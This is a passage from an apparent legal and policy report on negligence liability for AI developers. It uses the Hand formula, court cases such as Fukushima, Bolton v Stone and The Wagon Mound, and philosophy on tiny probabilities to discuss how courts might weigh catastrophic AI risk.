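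A company that investigates a risk can cite the investigation as evidence of care, but the same records can show that it knew of the danger and that its model was capable of causing the harm. This makes companies reluctant to investigate, and Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Under strict liability, a developer gets no credit for diligence, while evidence that its model caused harm is as damaging as it is under negligence. Strict liability might even encourage a developer to publish a model for anyone to download, since victims would then find it harder to prove which model an attacker had used.

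### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Japanese courts have spent years deciding whether the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) should have acted on one disputed estimate. In July 2002 a government body published an assessment of the chance of major earthquakes. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2008 a TEPCO unit used this assessment to estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could hit the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO had not built defenses against such a wave by March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

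CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an account by a Japanese anti-nuclear group, follows the main cases.

| Date | Court and case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial of three executives | Acquitted |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court, victims' claims against the government | Government not liable |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders' suit against executives | Four executives ordered to pay TEPCO over 13 trillion yen |
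| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal trial | Acquittals confirmed |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' suit | Payment order reversed |

The acquittals don't necessarily conflict with the payment order, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof. The two rulings in the shareholders' suit are harder to reconcile, since both courts considered the same assessment in the same case. The district court found that the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). It held that operators had to prevent a nuclear accident even if the possibility was remote, because one could lead to the collapse of the nation. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the High Court found the tsunami was not foreseeable. The High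 Court accepted that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but ruled that such long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

These were not negligence cases under the Hand formula, and the shareholders' suit concerned what the executives owed their own company. But both courts in that suit treated the assessment as something that either did or did not require action. The Hand formula would let a court give a doubtful estimate partial weight. Suppose that protecting the plant would have cost 50 billion yen and prevented a loss of 13 trillion yen. The break-even probability is about 0.4%. If the assessment had only one chance in ten of being sound, but implied a 5% chance of a flood if it was, the risk would be at least 0.5%. TEPCO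 should then have paid for the protection, even though the assessment was probably wrong. (These figures, apart from the 13 trillion yen, are invented.)

The answer also depends on which precaution the court is considering. CNIC quotes a warning in one of the rulings that halting the plant would have reduced the electricity supply and raised prices, with a huge effect on people's lives. Stopping a power station for years costs far more than waterproofing it, so only a much higher probability would justify it. An AI developer would likewise prefer to argue over whether the evidence justified withholding its model, while a plaintiff would do better to argue for a cheaper safeguard.

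In the victims' case against the government, the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a seawall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the actual one, which was larger and came from a different direction. That reasoning supports the defendant on causation, but it doesn't show that ignoring the prediction was reasonable.

### The suits to stop particle colliders

American and European courts avoided choosing between probability estimates in lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the project until scientists had shown that it would not destroy the Earth. They relied on a statute that requires environmental reviews of major federal projects. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had supplied only a small part of the money and did not control the collider. A federal appeals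 court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because the feared harm was speculative.

Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year. It held that the scale of a feared disaster, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse the complainant from explaining how the collider could cause it. This is a sensible minimum requirement, because without it anyone could stop any project by describing a large enough catastrophe. But it doesn't help a court choose between two sides that both have a coherent explanation, as they would in most disputes about AI.

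Eric Johnson, the law professor who traced CERN's changing safety arguments, thinks courts can and should evaluate such risks. A judge can't check the physics, but Johnson suggests that the judge can examine how researchers reached the estimate. The judge might ask how settled the theory is, how carefully the researchers worked, and whether they stood to gain from a particular answer.

Suppose the five experts who said 0.01% all work for the developer, and the jurors give each of them half as much weight as the others. The average rises only from 2.6% to 3.5%, but the median jumps from 0.01% to 1%, so the jurors would now find a breach using either figure. Johnson's method therefore matters most to a court that relies on the median. Experts on the other side may also have something to gain, for instance if their organizations raise money by warning about AI, and the jurors would have to discount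 them in the same way. The method also can't produce an estimate when nobody trustworthy has made one.

### Strict liability as a way around the choice

*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that disagreement about AI risk makes liability more useful. Regulators need some agreement about the danger before they can write rules, but a court can wait until someone is hurt and then make the developer pay. Weil favors strict liability in particular. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) says that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care required in a highly technical field. Under strict liability, the court in the example would not need to hear the nine experts.

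But under strict liability, the developer still has to estimate the risk before the accident, as Franzoni's 2021 model makes explicit. If the developer believes the risk is 0.01%, it expects the precaution to save it only $10 million in damages, so it won't spend $150 million on it. If the true risk is 1%, everyone else bears a danger that a negligence court might have required the developer to reduce. When victims think harm is more likely than the injurer does, Franzoni recommends strict liability with damages larger than the harm. For this developer to take the precaution, damages would have to be at least fifteen times the harm, or $3 trillion. No developer could pay that, and Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing certain bankruptcy under strict liability gains nothing by making the disaster less severe.

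Weil proposes compulsory insurance as a check on overconfident developers. A developer who thought its model was safe would have to convince an insurer, which would probably be more cautious and would charge for the risk from the start. This replaces the developer's guess with that of a company with money at stake. The insurer would have no record of past catastrophes either, but it could refuse to cover a model it didn't understand.

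Weil would add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a catastrophe too large to insure could have happened. In his example, an AI system harms 100 people in a clinical trial, and the jury finds that releasing it had created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer would pay an extra $2 billion, the expected loss from that catastrophe. Weil concedes that such a probability is very hard to estimate, but points out that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of it. He also thinks jurors would be better placed than regulators to make the estimate, because they would know how the system had failed.

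That knowledge would help, but the experts' disagreement would matter more here than under the Hand formula. A jury setting the extra damages would need the probability itself, while a court deciding whether the developer was negligent has to know only whether the risk was above 0.15%. If the nine experts testified about the $1 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages would be $100 million using the median of their estimates, about $1.1 billion using the geometric mean and about $26 billion using the average.

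## When a probability is too small to count

A developer may prefer to argue that the chance of a catastrophe was so small that any reasonable company would have ignored it, rather than dispute whether the risk was 0.01% or 1%. The Hand formula does not allow this defense, because every probability above zero counts if the loss is large enough. But people ignore small risks all the time, and courts have sometimes agreed that they may.

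### A cricket ball and an oil spill

On August 9, 1947, a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone as she stood outside her house in Cheetham Hill, in the north of England. A batsman had driven it nearly 100 yards, over a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. About six balls had reached the road in 38 years. Stone sued the cricket club for failing to take precautions. She lost at trial, won on appeal, and lost again in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Bolton v Stone* (1951).

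The five judges gave different reasons, which Gilles (2002) explains in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*. Three thought the club had to guard only against reasonably likely injuries. Lord Radcliffe thought the accident foreseeable, but so improbable that a reasonable man would have done nothing about it. Lord Reid would have considered the likelihood and seriousness of an injury, but not the cost of preventing it. He wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they could not do so without creating a substantial risk. He thought a reasonable man would disregard only an "extremely small" risk, and that this one was close to the borderline.

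None of the judges put a number on "extremely small". Six balls in 38 years is about one every six years. Assuming for illustration that one in a hundred such balls would hit somebody, the chance of an injury was about 1 in 630 a year. That is higher than many estimates of the risk from a single AI model. A developer may still have to consider its own risk, because a catastrophe is much worse than a blow from a cricket ball. Five months before *Bolton*, the same court had considered the case of a mechanic with one good eye who was blinded by a metal splinter after his employer gave him no goggles. All five judges agreed that the employer should have considered how bad an injury would be as well as how likely.

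Reid returned to small risks in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council better known as *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*. Careless engineers on the ship *Wagon Mound* had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing other ships, and two days later it caught fire. Furnace oil on water is so hard to light that the trial judge thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances.

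The ship's charterer still had to pay. Reid held that a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The charterer had no valid reason, because the spill was illegal and wasted its own oil. The result matches the Hand formula when B is zero, since any reduction in risk is then worth having. People may still ignore what Reid called "a mere possibility which would never influence the mind of a reasonable man".

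Gilles finds that later English judges cite the case as authority for weighing a risk against the cost of avoiding it. He finds none who relied on it for Reid's older idea that cost is irrelevant once a risk is substantial. Weil doubts that the older idea has any advantage over strict liability, at least when the victim was not careless.

These decisions don't bind American courts, but one American court has required a cheap eye test against a risk of 1 in 25,000. *The Wagon Mound* would still be an awkward precedent for a developer that had built a working filter and left it off. Leaving the filter on would have cost little, so the developer could hardly argue in its defense that the danger was remote.

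### One in a billion and one in a thousand

The best-known American figures for a negligible risk come from a regulatory case, the US Supreme Court's 1980 review of a rule on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It argued that nobody had shown any level to be safe, so it should choose the lowest one that industry could manage. The Court struck down the rule because OSHA had not found that the old limit posed a "significant" risk.

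Justice Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens let the agency decide where to draw the line between them. Chief Justice Burger added that the agency could leave "*de minimis*", or trifling, risks alone.

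Whether a risk looks trifling depends on the unit used to express it. If 330 million Americans each took three drinks of Stevens's water a day, about one of them would die of it every day. In the benzene case, an industry witness had estimated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. That is at most 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career.

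The decision interpreted a statute, so it doesn't control negligence cases. It required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but the agency didn't have to calculate the exact probability and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would want the same latitude.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers have a more basic worry about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The introductory article *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives on average, and many people would support it even though it will probably save nobody. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving ten trillion lives also saves ten on average, but far fewer people would choose it over saving one life for certain.

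Fanaticism is the view that the long shot is always better if the prize is large enough. In the terms of the Hand formula, it means that for any burden B, however heavy, and any probability p above zero, however small, there is some loss L for which

p × L > B.

Any L larger than B/p will do. So if L has no upper limit, the formula is fanatical.

The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no weapon talks someone into handing over a wallet by describing fantastic stakes. Suppose a stranger emails an AI developer and threatens to use the developer's model to kill everyone on Earth unless it pays him $10,000. The developer thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he will do it. If the lives of everyone alive are worth $114 quadrillion, the expected loss is $114,000, so the developer should apparently pay. If it lowers its estimate to one in a quadrillion, the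 expected loss is only $114. But the stranger can threaten future generations too, and if L has no limit, he can always make the threat big enough that the developer should apparently pay.

A court could reject this claim without any theory of small probabilities. The formula counts only the reduction in risk, and paying might not reduce it. The stranger might take the money and carry out his threat anyway, and paying would encourage other people to send similar emails. A court couldn't use this reasoning to reject a claim over the failure to adopt a safeguard that would lower the risk by one in a trillion.

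Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that someone who always maximizes expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* notes that this approach keeps the ordinary arithmetic for every outcome likely enough to count. It also lists objections, including that improbable events are sometimes important and that the cut-off is arbitrary. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the cut-off at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. A developer could use Buffon's figure to dismiss most of the risks this report covers.

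A cut-off also makes small differences in probability matter too much. Suppose a court ignores every risk below one in a million. A developer would have to count a 1.001-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of about $1, but could ignore a 0.999-in-a-million chance of human extinction, an expected loss of about $114 billion.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of resolving the paradox has a serious drawback. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for 100 years at 0.999 times that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so it seems foolish to refuse. After 50,000 trades, the prize is an unimaginably long life, but the chance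 of getting it is less than one in a billion trillion, and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who accepts every trade "reckless", which is nearly the same as fanatical. They call a person who stops at some point "timid", because that person turns down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of winning it. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

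The same argument works for harms. A person who is timid about harms will turn down a deal that makes a disaster much smaller but slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas think this is, if anything, harder to defend than timidity about prizes. An upper limit on L makes the formula timid in this way. If the formula counts only living people, L stops at $114 quadrillion, and the formula is no longer strictly fanatical. But L then includes nothing for the future generations that a disaster killing everyone would prevent. The limit doesn't remove the practical worry either, since a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction would still be worth $114 million.

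Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher who defends fanaticism, thinks the alternatives are worse. Some of them make today's choices depend on facts that seem irrelevant, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. But Beckstead and Thomas find that under reckless theories, any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, is better than any certain finite reward. The infinite expected losses in Weitzman's climate model raise a related problem. A middle view is that a rational person may, within limits, give very unlikely outcomes a lot of weight or only a little. If that is right, asking what a reasonable person would do can't settle how much weight to give them, and courts would have to choose a rule on other grounds, such as fairness to victims or ease of use.

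### A thousand small risks

A cut-off causes two more problems in court, and both are matters of arithmetic. Suppose developers release a thousand models, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

The expected loss from each release is $2 million, so the Hand formula would require a $1 million safeguard for each release if it removed that release's risk. If courts ignored risks below 1 in 10,000, no developer would have to buy the safeguard, and the 1% chance of catastrophe would remain.

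According to Gilles, English judges reason that if a defendant should have taken a precaution in the case before the court, it should have taken the same precaution in all similar cases. The court then considers the risks and costs of all those cases together. This works when one company is responsible for all the releases, but it is harder to apply if a thousand companies made one release each, because each could truthfully say that its own share of the risk was 1 in 100,000.

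Defendants can also get under a cut-off by dividing a large risk into small ones. Suppose a model carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe. The developer's expert could divide this into a thousand scenarios, each specifying a pathogen, a target city and a way of evading detection, and each with a probability of one in a million. Every scenario would then fall below a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, although the total risk is a hundred times the cut-off. Without a cut-off, dividing the risk would make no difference, because the expected losses of the scenarios add up to the same total.

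Precautions raise the same difficulty. If a hundred safeguards would each remove 1% of that 1-in-1,000 risk, each has a ΔP of 1 in 100,000. A court that ignored reductions of that size would require none of them, even if together they would remove the whole risk.

A court could avoid these results by applying the cut-off to the total risk of the defendant's activity instead of to one release, scenario or safeguard. But it would have to decide whether the activity was the model, everything the company does, or the AI industry as a whole. A broader definition would include more risk, so the cut-off would excuse fewer defendants.

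### Whether AI risks are that small

Most published estimates of the overall danger from AI are far too high for Pascal's mugging to be a good comparison. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Even the lower figure is almost four times the one-in-a-thousand risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might find significant. The median forecast of the chance that humans will cause an epidemic in a single year is 0.3%, and a quarter of the forecasts are 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or lower. But many things besides AI could cause such an epidemic, so these last two figures overstate AI's part.

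A negligence case concerns a much smaller probability than the total risk, because one developer's safeguard removes only part of that risk. If a safeguard removed a thousandth of the superforecasters' 0.38%, its ΔP would be about 1 in 260,000, roughly an American's chance of dying on the road in a couple of weeks. People wear seat belts against risks of that size. With L at $114 quadrillion, the safeguard would be worth over $400 billion, so the formula would require any such safeguard that a developer could afford.

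The objection is stronger when ΔP is close to the break-even probabilities for extinction. If L covers everyone alive, a $150 million precaution breaks even when it reduces the probability of extinction by about 1 in 760 million. That is roughly a three-millionth of the superforecasters' figure, and no test or forecast could show whether a safeguard reduced the risk by that much. A plaintiff who relied on such a number would be relying on the size of L. A court would have good reason to be suspicious, but it could reject the claim for lack of evidence that the precaution would have helped, without adopting a rule that all small probabilities are zero.

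Developers have an evidence problem too, because a developer that puts its risk at one in a billion is claiming to be almost certain that its reasoning contains no serious mistake. Ord and colleagues recommend allowing for the chance of such a mistake. A court that does so will raise the estimate, so rounding it down to zero would move it in the wrong direction.

### "Material" and "unreasonable" risks

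Legislatures have recently defined catastrophic AI risks, but they have put numbers only on the harm. For probability, they use words.

| Bill or law | Harm | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | "Unreasonable" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable" |
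| California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |

The figures in the last row also appear in Anterola, Ball and colleagues' *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which uses them as a benchmark for measuring AI risk. The number of deaths and the amount of damage are fairly consistent, since 50 deaths at $14.2 million each come to $710 million.

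Whether a risk is "unreasonable" normally depends on how hard it would be to remove, so a court applying SB 1047 would probably have compared costs and benefits much as it would in a negligence case. In *The Wagon Mound*, a very small risk was unreasonable because removing it cost nothing.

"Material" seems to describe the risk itself. Reid used the same word in *Bolton* for a risk that a careful person would take seriously, and he decided whether a risk was material by considering how likely the harm was and how serious it would be, not what prevention would cost. If American judges read the word the same way, a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction could be material while a 1-in-100,000 chance of $1 billion in damage was not. The expected loss is over $1 trillion in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

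A minimum size of harm can also exclude a large loss that is split across many incidents. SB 53 applies its $1 billion threshold for property damage to each incident separately. If a model helped criminals carry out a thousand separate thefts of $5 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. A negligence court has no such minimum and could hear a claim over any one of the thefts.

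### Limits with numbers in them

Some industries set numerical thresholds for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. Failures that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

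The probability that Stevens considered plainly insignificant for a glass of water is also the maximum that aviation allows for a failure in an hour of flight. Such a low limit makes sense because airlines fly so much. At 100 million flight-hours a year, a failure with that probability would happen about once a decade.

The upper nuclear limit can be stricter than the Hand formula. In Ramakrishnan's example, the most expensive safety regime leaves a 0.1% risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. A developer that adopted that regime would have taken reasonable care under the formula if no other worthwhile precaution was available. But if the 0.1% were a yearly risk and the nuclear limit applied, the risk would be ten times the limit and the developer couldn't release the model.

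A limit designed to protect each individual could be far too lax for a catastrophe. A 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 of the world's eight billion people gives the average person about a 1 in 27 million chance of dying from it each year. That is well below one in a million, yet it amounts to an average of 300 deaths a year. A limit for AI would therefore have to apply to the probability of the catastrophe itself, as the aviation figure does.

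AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to someone making a biological weapon) as too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company 0% on stating in numbers how much risk it will tolerate. The company described severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say what probability of such harm was too high. A court could therefore use the company's document to estimate L roughly, but not P.

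Anterola and colleagues propose basing limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm. For each way of attacking, they multiply the number of attempts per year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up the results:

extra harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI).

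Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the yearly harm rises by $80 million, to $180 million. The risk model then adjusts this increase for how the developer releases its system. Anyone can copy a downloadable AI model and strip out its safeguards, so releasing one may do several times as much harm as offering the same AI model through a controlled service.

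An attack's overall chance of success can rise faster than the chance of success at any single step. An attack that requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each step to 60%, the attack succeeds almost 8% of the time. A company that tested each step separately might see only modest improvements and miss that the overall risk had more than doubled.

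A limit on total expected harm avoids the problem of splitting because it applies to the expected harm from all ways of attacking combined. It also counts improbable attacks in proportion to their probability instead of dropping them. But it leaves out B, the burden of precautions, so a court using the Hand formula would still have to ask what it would have cost to reduce the harm.

The larger difficulty is finding figures to put in. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide harm a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central estimate, but 1% of the lowest and 0.1% of the highest. They chose many of the other values themselves, as illustrations. For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose watching how fast AI improves instead of estimating harm.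 For biological weapons, they propose no number because they found the evidence too thin. Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic differ so widely that the same model could pass or fail almost any limit, depending on whose forecast the regulator used.

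## Giving severe harm extra weight

Some lawyers think the Hand formula asks too little of people who endanger lives. They would keep the balancing, but require some precautions that cost more than the harm they avert. Under this rule, omitting a precaution is a breach if

B < k × ΔP × L,

where k is a disproportion multiplier, a number above 1.

Suppose a $150 million precaution lowers the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. This reduces the expected loss by $100 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the ordinary formula, in which k is 1, doesn't require it. If k is 2, the developer has to spend up to $200 million on the same reduction in risk, so skipping the precaution is negligent.

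Doubling k has the same effect on the verdict as doubling the estimate of ΔP. A k of 2 therefore changes the result only when a precaution costs between one and two times the expected harm it averts. Experts' estimates of AI risk often differ by a factor of ten or more, so the choice of expert will usually matter more than a multiplier of this size. A multiplier also does little for claims about extinction, because the probabilities involved are too small for anyone to measure. If L is $114 quadrillion, a k of 2 moves the break-even probability for the $150 million precaution from 1 in 760 million to about 1 in 1.5 billion.

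An obvious objection is that L already measures how severe the harm is, so multiplying by k counts severity twice, much as Posner counted a low probability twice when he reduced the value of a life for very small risks. Anyone who argues for a k above 1 therefore has to identify something that L leaves out.

### What the dead are owed

Geistfeld derives a multiplier of two from the fact that nobody can compensate the dead. He starts with the price a person would accept to bear a risk, called willingness to accept (WTA). Suppose a driver could remove a deadly risk to one pedestrian for $50, and the pedestrian would accept $30 to bear it. If the two could bargain, the driver would pay her $30 and save $20. The Hand formula copies the result of this bargain by letting him skip the precaution, because $50 is more than $30.

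But the driver never pays the pedestrian the $30 he owes her. If she survived her injuries, damages could in principle make up for this. Someone who would accept $5 to bear a 1-in-10,000 risk should receive $50,000 when an injury happens, which averages $5 for each time she faced the risk. A dead pedestrian can't receive anything, and wrongful-death law mostly compensates relatives for financial losses.

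Geistfeld would make the driver spend that $30 on her safety instead. It covers part of the $50, leaving a cost of $20, which is less than the $30 that the safety is worth to her. The driver now has to take the precaution. In symbols, the rule becomes

B − WTA < WTA, or B < 2 × WTA.

If WTA equals the expected loss, k is 2.

This argument answers the charge of double counting, because the first WTA is the value of the safety and the second is an unpaid debt. It is less successful at fixing the number. Geistfeld accepts that his approach doesn't require any particular weight. A k of 2 takes away the driver's windfall, but the pedestrian is still worse off than if he had stayed at home. A larger k would protect her better and cost him more, and Geistfeld leaves that choice to a judgment about fairness. (Keating avoids choosing a multiplier by asking which precautions are feasible.)

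### Whether an AI catastrophe is exempt

Geistfeld keeps the ordinary formula for three kinds of case. The first is product safety, because buyers pay for it through the product's price and wouldn't want the maker to spend $50 on a feature worth $30 to them. The second is risk that people impose on each other equally, as two drivers do, because both benefit from the care the law requires and both bear its burden. The third is precautions that protect many people at once.

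The first two exemptions don't fit an AI catastrophe. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought the model, and they pose no similar danger to its developer. But the exemption for numerous victims seems to fit exactly.

Geistfeld imagines one driver and ten pedestrians who all face the same risk. The ordinary formula adds up what safety is worth to all ten, so the driver has to spend up to 10 × WTA. A lone pedestrian could demand only 2 × WTA, even with the doubling. Each of the ten already benefits from five times as much spending as she could demand alone, so Geistfeld sees no unfairness to correct. The group could argue for 20 × WTA, but he considers 10 × WTA a fair compromise because it is near the middle of the range from 2 × WTA to 20 × WTA. For a catastrophe that threatens 100,000 people, the same reasoning gives a k of 1.

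Oddly, this means that a developer whose robot endangered one bystander would have to give her safety double weight, while a developer whose model might kill 100,000 people would not. The windfall argument also applies to any number of victims. Suppose the precaution again costs $50, and each of the ten pedestrians would accept $3 to bear the risk. If the driver skips the precaution and pays nobody, he still keeps $30 that he owes. Geistfeld can correctly reply that a lone pedestrian with a WTA of $3 could demand only $6 worth of care, so being in a group hasn't hurt anyone, but none of the ten has received the $3.

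Geistfeld also concedes that potential victims could accept any duty within the range. So his theory doesn't rule out a k of 2 for a catastrophe, but a plaintiff who cites him for that number will have to explain why Geistfeld's own exemption is wrong.

Another part of his theory could help plaintiffs more. When scientists can't determine how large a risk is, he would let regulators use the worst estimate that the evidence reasonably supports. Under this rule, one expert can decide the case. He argues that the people who profit from an activity should bear the cost of mistakes about its risks, and that they can pay for research to reduce the uncertainty. He applies this to genetically altered fish that could harm many bystanders. Replacing an estimate of 0.01% with one of 1% would raise the expected loss a hundredfold, far more than doubling it would. But he proposes the rule for regulators,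 and notes that tort law is usually meant to divide the burden of uncertainty equally between the two sides.

### The cost of bearing a risk

People often pay more for insurance than they expect to get back because they dislike risk. Markovits points out in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence* that the formula counts the average loss but not this cost of bearing risk. A court applying it can therefore excuse a defendant who skipped a precaution worth more to the victims than it would have cost.

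This gives k a definite value, at least for losses of money. Suppose a family has $100,000 and, as economists commonly assume, each halving of its wealth would hurt it equally. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing $10,000 is worth about $105 to the family, slightly more than the expected loss of $100. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing $90,000 is worth about $2,280, compared with an expected loss of $900. So k is about 1.05 for the smaller loss and 2.5 for the larger one.

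The size of k depends on how much of their wealth the victims could lose. If $200 billion in damage were spread evenly over the United States, each person would lose little and k would be close to 1. If it all fell on two million people in one city, they would lose $100,000 each, and k could be much larger unless they were insured.

The argument doesn't apply to deaths. Geistfeld notes that the price people put on a risk to their lives already includes their dislike of risk. A court that valued each death at $14.2 million and then multiplied by k for risk aversion would count that dislike twice.

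Markovits also warns against simply adding the cost of risk to the formula, because the verdict changes who bears the risk. Suppose the victims dread a loss that a large company could absorb easily. A precaution is worth its cost if the company isn't liable, because the victims then bear the risk. But if the court therefore holds the company liable for skipping the precaution, the company bears the risk instead, and the precaution may no longer be worth its cost. Markovits finds other cases in which no adjustment of this kind would lead to the right amount of care.

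The circularity would mostly disappear in a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for, since the victims would bear most of the loss whatever the court decided. Markovits thinks courts should count these costs, but admits they would rarely change the verdict.

### Steps that nobody can undo

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't get the copies back, so it gives up the chance to act on anything it learns later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value," and some people treat it as a reason to give irreversible harm extra weight.

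Suppose publishing a model would bring $3 billion in benefits, $500 million of it in the first year, but carry a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $2 billion. If the only alternative is never to publish, that precaution costs $3 billion in lost benefits and prevents $2 billion in expected loss, so the formula allows publication.

Suppose the developer could instead offer the model through a controlled service for a year, and would learn by the end of that year whether publication was safe. Waiting would cost the first year's $500 million and carry a 1% chance of giving up the remaining $2.5 billion, for an expected cost of about $525 million. It would avert the same $2 billion, so publishing immediately is negligent.

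The ordinary formula reaches this result without a multiplier, as long as the plaintiff names delay as the precaution. Adding a k for irreversibility would count the value of waiting twice. The result also depends on how much the developer would learn by waiting. If a year of controlled use would expose only one dangerous model in ten, waiting would avert $200 million in expected harm and cost just over $500 million. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example when patients die before a useful model reaches their doctors.

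In 2006 Sunstein proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. Under the first, regulators should give something up to keep their options open, as the developer does by waiting. The mildest version of the second amounts to the Hand formula with a careful estimate of L, since regulators should take the expected loss seriously even when the worst outcome is improbable, and should include the further harm that spreads through a damaged society.

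A stronger version of Sunstein's principle adds a margin of safety, which society would buy much as people buy insurance. This amounts to setting k above 1. Sunstein doesn't give the margin a value, because the right size depends on what people would have to give up for it. He has also criticized broader precautionary principles for forbidding every option when all the options are risky. Anyone applying his principle would therefore have to ask whether the precaution could lead to a catastrophe too.

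### Gross disproportion in Britain

British safety law has in effect used a multiplier since 1949. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a summary of workplace safety cases, describes how an underground road in a coal mine collapsed on a Mr. Edwards. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the road would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep such roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable".

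In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which the widow won, Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner relying on this exception had to show a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The risk had to be insignificant by comparison, so it was not enough to show that the burden of the precaution somewhat outweighed its benefit.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry summary of the safety regulator's views, gives the test as a formula. A company may skip a safety measure if the ratio of its costs to its benefits exceeds a "disproportion factor", k.

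The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, has no formula for choosing the factor and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it. It does report some rules of thumb from its submission to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The table applies them to the $200 billion catastrophe.

| k | Where British regulators have used it | Most a developer must spend to cut the risk by 0.05 points | Break-even risk reduction for a $150 million precaution |
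|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere (the ordinary Hand formula) | $100 million | 0.075 points |
| 2 | Low risks to the public | $200 million | 0.0375 points |
| 3 | Risks to workers (the maximum) | $300 million | 0.025 points |
| 10 | High risks to the public | $1 billion | 0.0075 points |

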